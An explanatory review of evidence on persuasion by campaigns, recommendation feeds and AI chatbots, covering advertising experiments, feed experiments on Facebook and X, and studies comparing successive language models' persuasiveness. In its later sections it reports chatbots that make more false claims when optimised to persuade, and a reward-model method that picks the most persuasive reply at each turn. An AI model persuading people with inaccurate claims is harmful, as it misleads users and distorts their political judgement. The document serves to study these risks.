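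David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute gave "just as much persuasive advantage" as targeting on several. A campaign may get most of the benefit from knowing something as basic as a voter's party, without the psychological profile that Cambridge Analytica was selling. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no clear benefit from tailoring messages written by GPT-4.

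*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) is more favourable to personality targeting. Its simulation suggests that matching messages to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. But it counts people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement's persuasiveness above the middle of the scale. People can admire an argument without changing their minds, so the number of votes changed would probably be smaller.

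### The small effects of campaigns

Field experiments measure persuasion during a real election. A campaign chooses at random which voters to visit, call or write to, and researchers later compare them with the voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They then ran nine more with Working America, a labour organisation, which also averaged zero.

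Individual campaigns can still do better than the average of zero. In a summary of the research for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman describe one state where Working America used early experiments to find out which voters were responding, then concentrated on people like them. This gained 5.6 votes for every 100 conversations, which is a large effect for this field and the best evidence here that testing can rescue a failing campaign. It also took a lot of work, and few of the campaigns in other experiments managed anything like it.

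Television advertisements do slightly better, at least when researchers measure the effect straight away. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential election on 34,000 people. Over 29 weeks they showed some participants campaign advertisements and others a commercial for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the second effect could be due to chance.

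Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects that cancelled out, as could happen if an advertisement won over Democrats and repelled Republicans. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and voters in battleground states responded much like voters elsewhere. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment on online advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times, and also found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in the targeted precincts.

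### Testing many advertisements and running the best

Testing may still be worth the money. Hewitt and colleagues analysed all 146 experiments that 51 mostly Democratic campaigns ran on Swayable, a commercial testing platform, in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so campaigns hiding their failures could not have caused the kind of exaggeration that distorts published elasticities.

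The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects of individual advertisements typically differed from these averages by about half. Theories of persuasion didn't reliably predict which advertisements would work better. Researchers checked whether it helped to be angry or positive, offer new facts, or feature ordinary people, among other features. Hardly any feature helped consistently, and some that helped in 2018 didn't in 2020. Campaigns therefore have to keep testing, because what they learned in the last election may no longer apply.

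The value of choosing the best advertisement depends on how much they vary. If the true effects follow a bell curve and the test is perfectly accurate, then

Expected effect of the best = average effect + spread × *m*,

where *m* grows with the number of advertisements. It is about 1.5 for ten, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. In the 2020 presidential race the average was 0.8 points and the spread 0.3. The best of ten would then move voting intentions by about 1.3 points, the best of a hundred by 1.6 and the best of a thousand by 1.8. The first ten advertisements raise the effect by more than half, but the next 990 add only about as much again. Real tests are noisy, so actual gains would be lower.

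Even so, the gains from testing could decide a close election. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that normally wins one vote for every $200 of advertising. The campaign pays $15,000 to make each advertisement and $2.50 for each person in a test. With $5 million to spend, it wins 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,200 more with it. With $1 million, it wins 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it, which is a smaller percentage gain. The simulated campaigns do best when they spend roughly a tenth of their budget on tests.

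These simulations assume that an advertisement that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better on the air. The researchers know of no study that has tested this. Effects certainly shrink outside the survey, where people talk over the television and forget what they saw. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* puts the reduction at a factor of about 100, so an advertisement that moves voting intentions by 1.5 points in a survey might move them by only 0.015 points outside it.

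### Better methods without larger effects

Like AI, advertising and campaigning have kept improving. Advertisers and campaigners went from counting coupons to running randomised tests on half a million people, and they got better at finding out which messages worked. Yet the effect of one advertisement on one person is still small, and there is no good evidence that it has grown. The evidence for the earlier decades is thin, since researchers in Hopkins's day didn't run experiments like those of 2016. Still, if testing alone could make advertisements very persuasive, a century of it should have done so by now.

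AI could differ from this precedent because it can learn faster and needs fewer people. A copywriter writes a handful of versions, waits for results and tries to work out why one did best. A language model can write a thousand versions overnight, and software can test them, train the model on the most successful ones and repeat the process, much as automated feeds already adjust what they show. Every copy of the model gets the improvements at once, whereas a campaign's analysts disperse after election day. Audiences may not be able to keep up. If people take years to see through a tactic and AI can find the next one in a week, the learning that Friestad and Wright describe would protect them less than it did against human advertisers.

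The small gain between the tenth advertisement and the thousandth suggests that writing more versions will not achieve much by itself. AI would have to make the average message more persuasive or find kinds of message that human advertisers never tried. Conversation might be one, because a chatbot, unlike a television advertisement, can answer a person's particular objection. GPT-4o moved opinion much further in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues than the average campaign advertisement moved voting intentions, but it was arguing about policies, while the advertisements were trying to change votes in much less time.

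Data on whether somebody clicked or said they agreed can reach a model within minutes, but data on how they voted may take months, and automation does not shorten that wait. A model trained on the quick signals could become very good at winning clicks and polite agreement while changing few votes.

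## Recommendation systems that improve while people use them

The software behind a recommendation feed, which chooses the videos or posts each user sees, collects new results every time somebody scrolls, whereas a campaign tests its advertisements every few weeks at best. Feeds are the closest precedent for AI chatbots because engineers keep changing both after release.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

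In early 2011 YouTube's engineers applied machine learning to its recommendations and set it to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but people often moved from one video to the next without finishing them, according to Business Insider. So in 2012 the company changed the target to time watched, starting with Suggested Videos in March. The Next Web (2012) reported in October that search results would follow. In its announcement, YouTube said its experiments had led to less clicking and more watching.

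Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe a later version of the system. It works as a loop:

1. One model cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, using what the person has watched and searched for.
2. A second model predicts how long the person would watch each candidate.
3. The software sorts the candidates by that prediction and shows the top few.
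4. Servers log which videos the person clicked, which they ignored, and how long they watched.
5. Engineers train new models on the logs, and use A/B tests on live traffic to decide whether a new version is better.

The choice of target in the second step makes a large difference. Suppose people click on video A 10% of the time and watch it for 30 seconds, but click on video B only 4% of the time and watch it for 300 seconds.

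Expected watch time = chance of a click × watch time after a click

A: 0.10 × 30 = 3 seconds
B: 0.04 × 300 = 12 seconds

A system that maximises clicks shows A, and one that maximises watch time shows B.

Covington and colleagues predict watch time with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds that something happens. They weight each clicked video by the seconds watched and give each ignored video a weight of one. If YouTube shows video B 1,000 times, and 40 people watch for 300 seconds each while 960 ignore it, the weighted odds are 12,000 ÷ 960 = 12.5, close to the true average of 12 seconds. The approximation works because people click on only a small share of the videos they see.

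Larger models made better predictions. Covington and colleagues took pairs of videos that a user had seen on the same page, one clicked and one ignored, and checked which the model scored higher. A model with no hidden layers (the intermediate stages of a neural network) scored the ignored video higher in pairs that accounted for 41.6% of watch time. With three hidden layers, this fell to 34.6%.

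The loop can also reinforce its own mistakes. A system trained only on its own recommendations would rarely get data on whether people liked anything else, so the engineers included videos people had watched on other websites. Video makers also respond to the target. YouTube warned them that some had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one. Shortening didn't help, because the company was optimising for longer viewing sessions.

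### What the companies report about time spent

All the figures below come from the companies themselves.

| Date | Company's claim |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | YouTube: over 4 billion hours watched a month |
| February 2017 | YouTube: 1 billion hours watched a day |
| April 2023 | Meta: AI recommendations had raised time on Instagram by more than 24% since it launched Reels, its short videos |
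| October 2023 | Meta: better recommendations had raised time on Facebook by 7% and on Instagram by 6% that year |
| July 2025 | Meta: better recommendations had raised time on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6% in one quarter |
| January 2026 | Meta: US watch time for Reels was up more than 30% in a year |

YouTube's daily viewing rose about 7.5 times between the first two dates. Much of that increase must have come from new users, smartphones and a larger stock of videos. Meta's claims for 2023 and July 2025 are more informative because the company attributes the gains to recommendations and can measure such gains with A/B tests. But it doesn't publish those tests, and it made the claims to investors, who want people to spend more time seeing advertisements.

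YouTube (2012) told video makers that the site had "a lot of growing to do" because households still watched several hours of television a day.

### Attention and belief

A feed that takes up more of people's time does not necessarily change more of their opinions. Engineers train feeds on attention because the logs record what people watched but not whether it changed their minds, so any effect on belief is a by-product. That effect could still be large, since the posts that hold attention may favor one political side or make opponents look worse than they are.

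Optimising for belief would require a measure of belief to train on. A platform could get one by surveying users, and chatbot developers can train a model directly on measured attitude change. Only the quantity in the second step of YouTube's loop would have to change.

### Switching off the algorithm in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, they gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the rest with the usual algorithm.

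People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), those on Facebook saw almost half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no change in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

Two companion experiments also found no effect on political attitudes. In one, Facebook removed posts that other users had reshared. In the other, it cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and none of eight attitude measures changed detectably. Iyer's possible explanations include that political news is a small part of what people see on Facebook and that opinions are hard to shift during a presidential election.

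Meta changed its algorithm during the chronological-feed experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, partly to stop false claims of voter fraud from spreading. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which affected the control group. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

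Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when the emergency measures could have had an effect. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and the measures might explain a considerable part of that gap. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods only partly overlap. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results.

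The dispute is mainly about what people saw. It weakens the experiment as evidence about Facebook's ordinary algorithm, though it doesn't show that the algorithm changed people's politics. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but Meta didn't have to register changes to the system they were studying. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did.

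### Experiments on X without the company's help

Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to run experiments of this kind and rarely get it, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did not need that cooperation for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), because they used a browser extension that reordered posts on X (formerly Twitter) before the user saw them. *Science* published the work in November 2025.

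A language model scored each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarising. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users. After three days without changes, the extension pushed polarising posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

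Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.1 points warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Stanford University (2025) equates two points with about three years of change in American attitudes. That comparison makes the effect sound more lasting than has been shown, because the final survey came the day after the experiment. The effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the warmer group. Still, the results in both directions suggest that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents.

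Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move, so their experiment shows what a feed could do rather than what X's own algorithm did. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Depending on which feed they had used before, participants switched the algorithm on, switched it off, or kept the feed they had.

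Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Party allegiance and hostility to the other party didn't change detectably.

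Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. A shortage of participants cannot easily explain this, since about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those activists' posts would still appear in a chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off does not undo its effect.

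This could also explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years, which may have been too late to see one. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that the researchers couldn't measure, and results from X may not apply to Facebook. The bias towards conservative posts could also be specific to one company and one period.

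None of these experiments shows that feeds have become more persuasive, because none tested successive versions of one algorithm in the same way. The companies' figures suggest that feeds have become better at holding attention, but their effect on people's beliefs may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### How users responded

Users have mostly accepted algorithmic feeds. When Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, 76% of participants were using X's algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. When Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm in a separate experiment, some people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, where algorithms also chose the videos.

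People learned to ignore banner advertisements because they could recognise them. They are unlikely to learn from experience to discount a change in the order of posts, which is much harder to notice. About three-quarters of Piccardi's participants reported no impact on their experience of X, although the extension had been moving posts up or down for many of them.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's main response was the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. That was about 11 years after YouTube began using watch time to rank videos and seven after Twitter introduced its ranked feed. In March 2022, China had begun requiring platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations.

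The EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms of every size, but its strictest duties fall on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, assess each year whether their systems endanger, for example, elections or public health, and give approved researchers access to data. All but the smallest companies must explain the main criteria their platforms use to recommend content. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

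Enforcement took longer still. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta must stop returning Dutch users to the feed based on profiling after they had chosen a different one. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design, including its personalised recommendations, was addictive enough to break the law.

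On a favourable reading, this is regulation adapting successfully to changing technology. The Act defines a recommender system by what it does, not by its algorithm, so its duties still apply when a company replaces the model. In January 2026 the Commission extended an existing investigation of X to cover its move to recommendations based on Grok, an AI model, without needing a new law. The data that researchers are entitled to could also help settle disputes like the one over Facebook's emergency changes.

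On a less favourable reading, Europe has changed its procedures but has not yet shown that feeds do less harm. People got the choice of an unprofiled feed after years of following accounts that algorithms had shown them, and the X experiment suggests that switching the algorithm off at that point changes little. Companies can also withdraw protections faster than regulators can assess them. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that in January 2025 Meta told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation in the United States, where the Act doesn't apply.

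The less favourable reading fits the evidence better so far, because nobody has shown that the Act has made feeds less harmful or more useful. But the delay doesn't prove that feeds changed too fast for lawmakers. The basic loop was publicly known by 2016, and requiring platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling would have made as much sense then as in 2023.

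## Whether newer AI models are more persuasive

Researchers can compare successive chatbots more easily than successive versions of a social media feed, because they can often use an old model and a new one at the same time and have both argue for the same policy.

Anthropic published an early comparison of its models' persuasiveness in April 2024. Its researchers asked people how far they agreed with a claim before and after reading a short argument for it. Each new generation of models moved opinions further than the last, among both the smaller models and the larger ones. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's work among the studies that found larger models more persuasive, and notes that this effect may have a ceiling. But Anthropic's comparison could not show whether the gains came from scale, post-training or something else.

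### More computation, same post-training

In a 2025 study of 76,977 people and 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues separated the effects of scale from those of post-training. To isolate scale, they trained open models, which anyone can download and modify, on the same 100,000 example conversations. They also tested models that companies had post-trained with their own undisclosed methods.

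| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| All models together | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |

Scale clearly increased persuasiveness when post-training was the same. Among the developers' own models there was no reliable relationship, and the interval includes both a loss and a gain as large as the one for open models. Differences in post-training may have hidden a benefit from scale in these models.

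The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8 points, higher than two models trained with more computation. GPT-4.5 scored 10.5 points with an estimated five times as much training computation as GPT-4o, and xAI's Grok-3 scored 9.1 points with about twelve times as much. The computation figures are outside estimates because neither OpenAI nor xAI publishes them.

### Turning the slope into a yearly trend

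The slope for all models together can be converted into a forecast. Suppose the computation used to train leading models grows fivefold every year. A fivefold increase is about 0.70 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so

Yearly gain = 1.59 × log₁₀ 5 = 1.59 × 0.70 ≈ 1.1 pp.

The interval around the slope implies a gain of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 points a year. If computation only doubled each year, the gain would be about 0.5 points.

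This forecast could mislead for two reasons. Newer models don't always use more computation. The March 2025 GPT-4o came out a month after GPT-4.5, but its estimated scale was less than a fifth as large. Post-training can also matter more than scale. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two GPT-4o releases directly, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the gap between their separate averages. The releases were less than eight months apart, while scaling alone, at 1.1 points a year, would take more than three years to produce the same gain.

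Among the OpenAI models in that experiment, release date predicted persuasiveness better than scale did. The August 2024 GPT-4o was the least persuasive, GPT-4.5 from February 2025 came next, and the March 2025 GPT-4o was the most persuasive. Three releases from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but they fit the claim that newer models are more persuasive, provided the claim doesn't attribute the improvement to scale.

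### How the reward model chose replies

OpenAI hasn't explained which change made GPT-4o more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of post-training aimed only at persuasion. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The persuasive effect rose by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, which is a model that scores the output of another one. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, until it could predict that movement from the conversation so far. They then used it at every turn:

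1. The participant sends a message.
2. The chatbot drafts at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model predicts how persuasive each draft would be, given everything both sides have written.
4. The software sends the draft with the highest prediction and discards the rest.

Suppose a participant opposes nuclear power because of the waste. One draft gives the volume of waste a power station produces, another contains a story about an engineer, and a third contains a question about what worries the participant most. If the reward model predicts that the participant's agreement would be 54 out of 100 after the first draft, 51 after the second and 49 after the third, the participant sees only the first.

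The gain comes from selection, not from the chatbot learning anything. A campaign gains in much the same way when it tests many advertisements and runs the best one. But here the software chooses using a prediction instead of a test on real people, and it can make a new choice for every reply.

Selecting replies made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It lifted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, a model with an estimated 50 times its scale. (This is awkward for laws that use training computation to decide which models need oversight.)

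The same method helped the developers' own models much less, with no detectable effect in one experiment and a gain of 0.8 points in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so choosing among 12 nearly identical drafts helps very little. They also think selection could do more than their method showed, because every draft in a conversation followed the same persuasive strategy.

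*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from similar tools. The study also used an 8-billion-parameter model, but its 835 American participants read the model's arguments instead of talking to it. Training on examples of persuasive writing increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments had no detectable additional effect. Text from GPT-4, a much larger model, was no more persuasive than neutral text.

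Dalmiere and colleagues averaged fewer than 170 people per group, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from the last stage. Their method also changed the model itself, whereas the reward model only chose among a model's replies. The two studies' results differ on which kind of post-training works, but in both, post-training made a small model more persuasive without any increase in scale.

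### Prompts, personal details and false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, and the one telling the model to rely on facts and evidence worked best. Some well-known techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. These included moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views.

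Personalisation made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments added details such as age, education and party. Across all methods, personalisation raised the persuasive effect by 0.4 points, and no single method raised it by more than 1 point.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion much better. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

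More of those claims were false. Under the fact-based instructions, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all instructions, its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 release's. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. GPT-4o checked the claims, which could be a problem when it judged its own, but on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

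The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When told to make up information, the largest Llama model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model prompted for more facts runs out of accurate ones. Scale didn't involve the same trade-off, since among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive the best combination of model, instructions, post-training and personalisation could be. It moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it moved opinion by 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

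### Seven models from four companies

The models in that study were no longer the newest by the time *Science* published it in December 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 Americans. The first experiment, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November, kept Grok 4 and replaced the others with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.

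The models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition raised the share of people who agreed by 20.3 percentage points, while a 43-second video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage raised opposition by 13.6 points. The video on that issue failed to play, so the researchers compared the chatbots' result with an estimate of 5.9 points adapted from an earlier study. Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from longer exposure, since participants could talk to them for up to 500 seconds.

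Newer models were not necessarily more persuasive than older models from other companies. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, later than the other models in the first experiment, yet it was the least persuasive on immigration and the second least persuasive on the minimum wage. Claude was the most persuasive on both.

Chen and colleagues also randomly assigned each chatbot either a plain instruction to persuade or the exact fact-based prompt that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The figures below are percentage-point increases in the share of people taking the chatbot's side, averaged across the two issues.

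| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Fact-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The prompt that made models more persuasive in the 2025 study made both GPT models less persuasive here. In November, GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four models with the plain prompt and the smallest with the fact-based one. Whether GPT-5 is more persuasive than GPT-4.1 also depends on the prompt. The November figures are uncertain by several points, so small differences in the table mean little, but a test with only one prompt could clearly get the ranking wrong.

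Chen and colleagues searched the conversations for an explanation. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging, but not in those that relied more on sources and numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the importance of claims in the 2025 study, though one team counted claims and the other had a model rate how prominent the evidence was. The chatbots may also have suggested actions mainly to people who were already starting to agree.

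### Comparing generations through Grok 4

The August and November results can't be compared directly because the chatbot argued the same position to everyone in August, including people who already agreed, but always argued against the participant's own view in November. Both experiments included Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline, assuming xAI didn't change it in between.

When the chatbots argued for in-state tuition, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.6 points with Sonnet 4 to 12.3 with Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's lead grew from 2.1 to 6.1 and GPT's from 0.2 to 3.4. When they argued against the minimum wage, Claude and Gemini again increased their leads, and GPT went from 1.0 point behind Grok 4 to 3.8 ahead.

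The evidence for progress in all three families is weaker than it seems. All the leads depend on the same few Grok 4 results, so if Grok 4 did badly in November by chance, every other model would appear to have improved. The November participants all disagreed with the chatbot at the start, which left more people to win over and could have widened the gap between good and bad persuaders. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of Google's cheaper models, so comparing it with Gemini 3 does not separate the effect of generation from that of price range.

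Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their best evidence is a similar experiment in which members of the same team found no significant difference between an earlier Claude model and campaign advertisements. That suggests improvement, but it doesn't show that general capability caused it. Companies also change how they post-train models, and the GPT-4o releases show that post-training can have a large effect.

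In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues used six models, from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and described Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer. It was among the newest of the six, which also fits the idea that newer models are more persuasive. But they designed the study to compare AI with people, and they didn't use every model in every experiment.

Together, these results make it likely that a developer's new models tend to be more persuasive than the ones they replace. There is too little evidence to say that this is true of every release, or to estimate the usual gain reliably.

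### The meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which should help when each is too small to be conclusive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, with 12 usable results from 17,422 participants. Its search ended in May 2025, so it includes none of the newer models above.

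The analysis compared three groups of models: GPT-3 and 3.5, GPT-4 and its variants, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7. It found no significant difference between them. But each group had only three to five results, so only a very large difference would have been detected, and this is poor evidence that the models were equally persuasive. The analysis also measured each model's advantage over human-written or human-delivered messages, which varied from study to study. A persuasive model might therefore look weak because the human messages in its study were also persuasive.

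When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for topic and for whether people had a conversation or read a single message, the older GPT-3 models came out more persuasive than the GPT-4 models. If this result is reliable, it would contradict the premise that AI's power to persuade keeps improving. But they estimated six quantities from 12 results, and they warn that their statistical model may fit noise.

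Another reason for doubt is that the adjusted comparison relies mainly on two studies that measured different outcomes, so we can learn very little from it about GPT-3 and GPT-4. Every GPT-3 result came from single messages, and the only GPT-4 results from single messages came from a study of health stories. The comparison is therefore mainly between those stories and GPT-3's messages about vaccination. Participants in the vaccination study rated how effective the messages seemed, while those in the story study reported their support for a policy or their own intentions.

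### Why the results don't form one trend line

The larger studies invite a different mistake, because their headline effects seem to rise over time.

| Study | Issues | Measure | Average AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 707 | Shift on a 100-point scale | 9.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2025 experiment | 2 | Increase in the share taking the AI's side | 13.6 and 20.3 |
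| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, first two experiments | 10 | Shift on a 100-point scale | 13.9 |

Measuring how far people move on a 100-point scale can give different results from measuring the share who support a policy. Someone who goes from strongly to mildly opposing a policy moves a long way on the scale without adding to that share, while a much smaller move from neutral to mildly in favour does add to it.

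The first and last rows use the same kind of scale, but the studies differed in other ways. The 2025 average covers all eight sets of instructions and includes some very small models, while the 2026 study used only leading models with the fact-based instructions. The 2026 conversations typically lasted 14 minutes instead of nine, and debaters had chosen issues they expected to argue well. Better models may account for some of the 4.5-point difference, but this comparison can't show how much.

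A fair test would randomly assign each person to one of several successive models from the same developer, test all the models in the same weeks, and keep the rest of the experiment the same. Each model would need several prompts, because a prompt that suits one generation may make the next less persuasive. To separate the effects of scale and post-training, researchers would also need open models that differ in only one of the two.

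Such a test would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models,

People needed per model ≈ 16 × (spread ÷ difference)²,

where the spread is how much individual results vary around the average. If the spread is 20 points, detecting the 1.1-point yearly gain from the scaling forecast takes about 5,300 people per model. A gap of 3.5 points, like the one between the GPT-4o releases, takes only about 520. Chen and colleagues had around 1,200 per model in their second experiment, enough to find a big jump between generations but not a typical year of scaling.

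Developers often withdraw old models, so researchers can't always test them against newer ones later. Researchers could instead include the same downloaded open model in every new experiment. Its developer can't change it, so any change in its persuasive effect would have to come from the participants or the setting, and researchers could allow for that when judging the newer models.

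## Superhuman persuasion: definitions, forecasts and tests

A new chatbot can be more persuasive than the one it replaced but less persuasive than a good salesman. To find out whether AI has overtaken human persuaders, researchers have to compare it with people, and they first have to decide which people. "Superhuman persuasion" has at least three meanings, and forecasters haven't always said which one they meant.

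### Better than whom, and at what

An AI is superhuman at persuasion in the lay sense if it persuades better than ordinary people, in the expert sense if it persuades better than people with training or unusual talent, and in the strong sense if it can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. An AI could persuade slightly better than every expert and still fall far short of the strong sense.

An AI can be superhuman in the lay sense without being very persuasive. Suppose a researcher pays 100 strangers a flat fee to argue for a sugar tax, and a chatbot is more persuasive than they are. Some of the strangers may have written as little as possible. For a fair comparison, the researcher should pay them more when they persuade someone.

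The expert sense is harder to apply to an AI that beats a champion debater only by writing faster, producing, say, five times as many sentences of no better quality. In typed conversation the AI's win should still count, though the debater might think it unfair, because nobody makes a chatbot slow down in real life. The win might not carry over to a spoken debate, where neither side can talk much faster than the audience can follow.

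The strong sense requires the ability to persuade a wide range of people of a wide range of beliefs. A fraudster who emails a million people and gets 50 of them to send their savings has persuaded people of something extraordinary, but far too few of them to qualify. Someone who forges a warning that the tap water is poisoned might stop nearly a whole town from drinking it, but wouldn't qualify either, because he couldn't also convince the town that water is dry.

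### The forecasts

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected AI persuasion tools to improve gradually and slowly, while defences improved too. He thought societies would reason somewhat worse as a result, but not massively worse. He also imagined an "Imperius Curse", named after a Harry Potter spell, that could make its target adopt an entire ideology. He presumed it wouldn't work on humans, so his forecast didn't depend on it. He argued that much smaller gains would matter, such as a tool that made requests 30% more likely to succeed.

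Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a test in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Someone learns that they are about to talk to an AI avatar that may lie to them and show them fake videos, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI shows "highly competent persuasion" if there is about a 50% chance that the person will trust it more than other sources of information for the next few days. This is close to the strong sense, since someone who trusts one source above all others will probably accept much of what it says.

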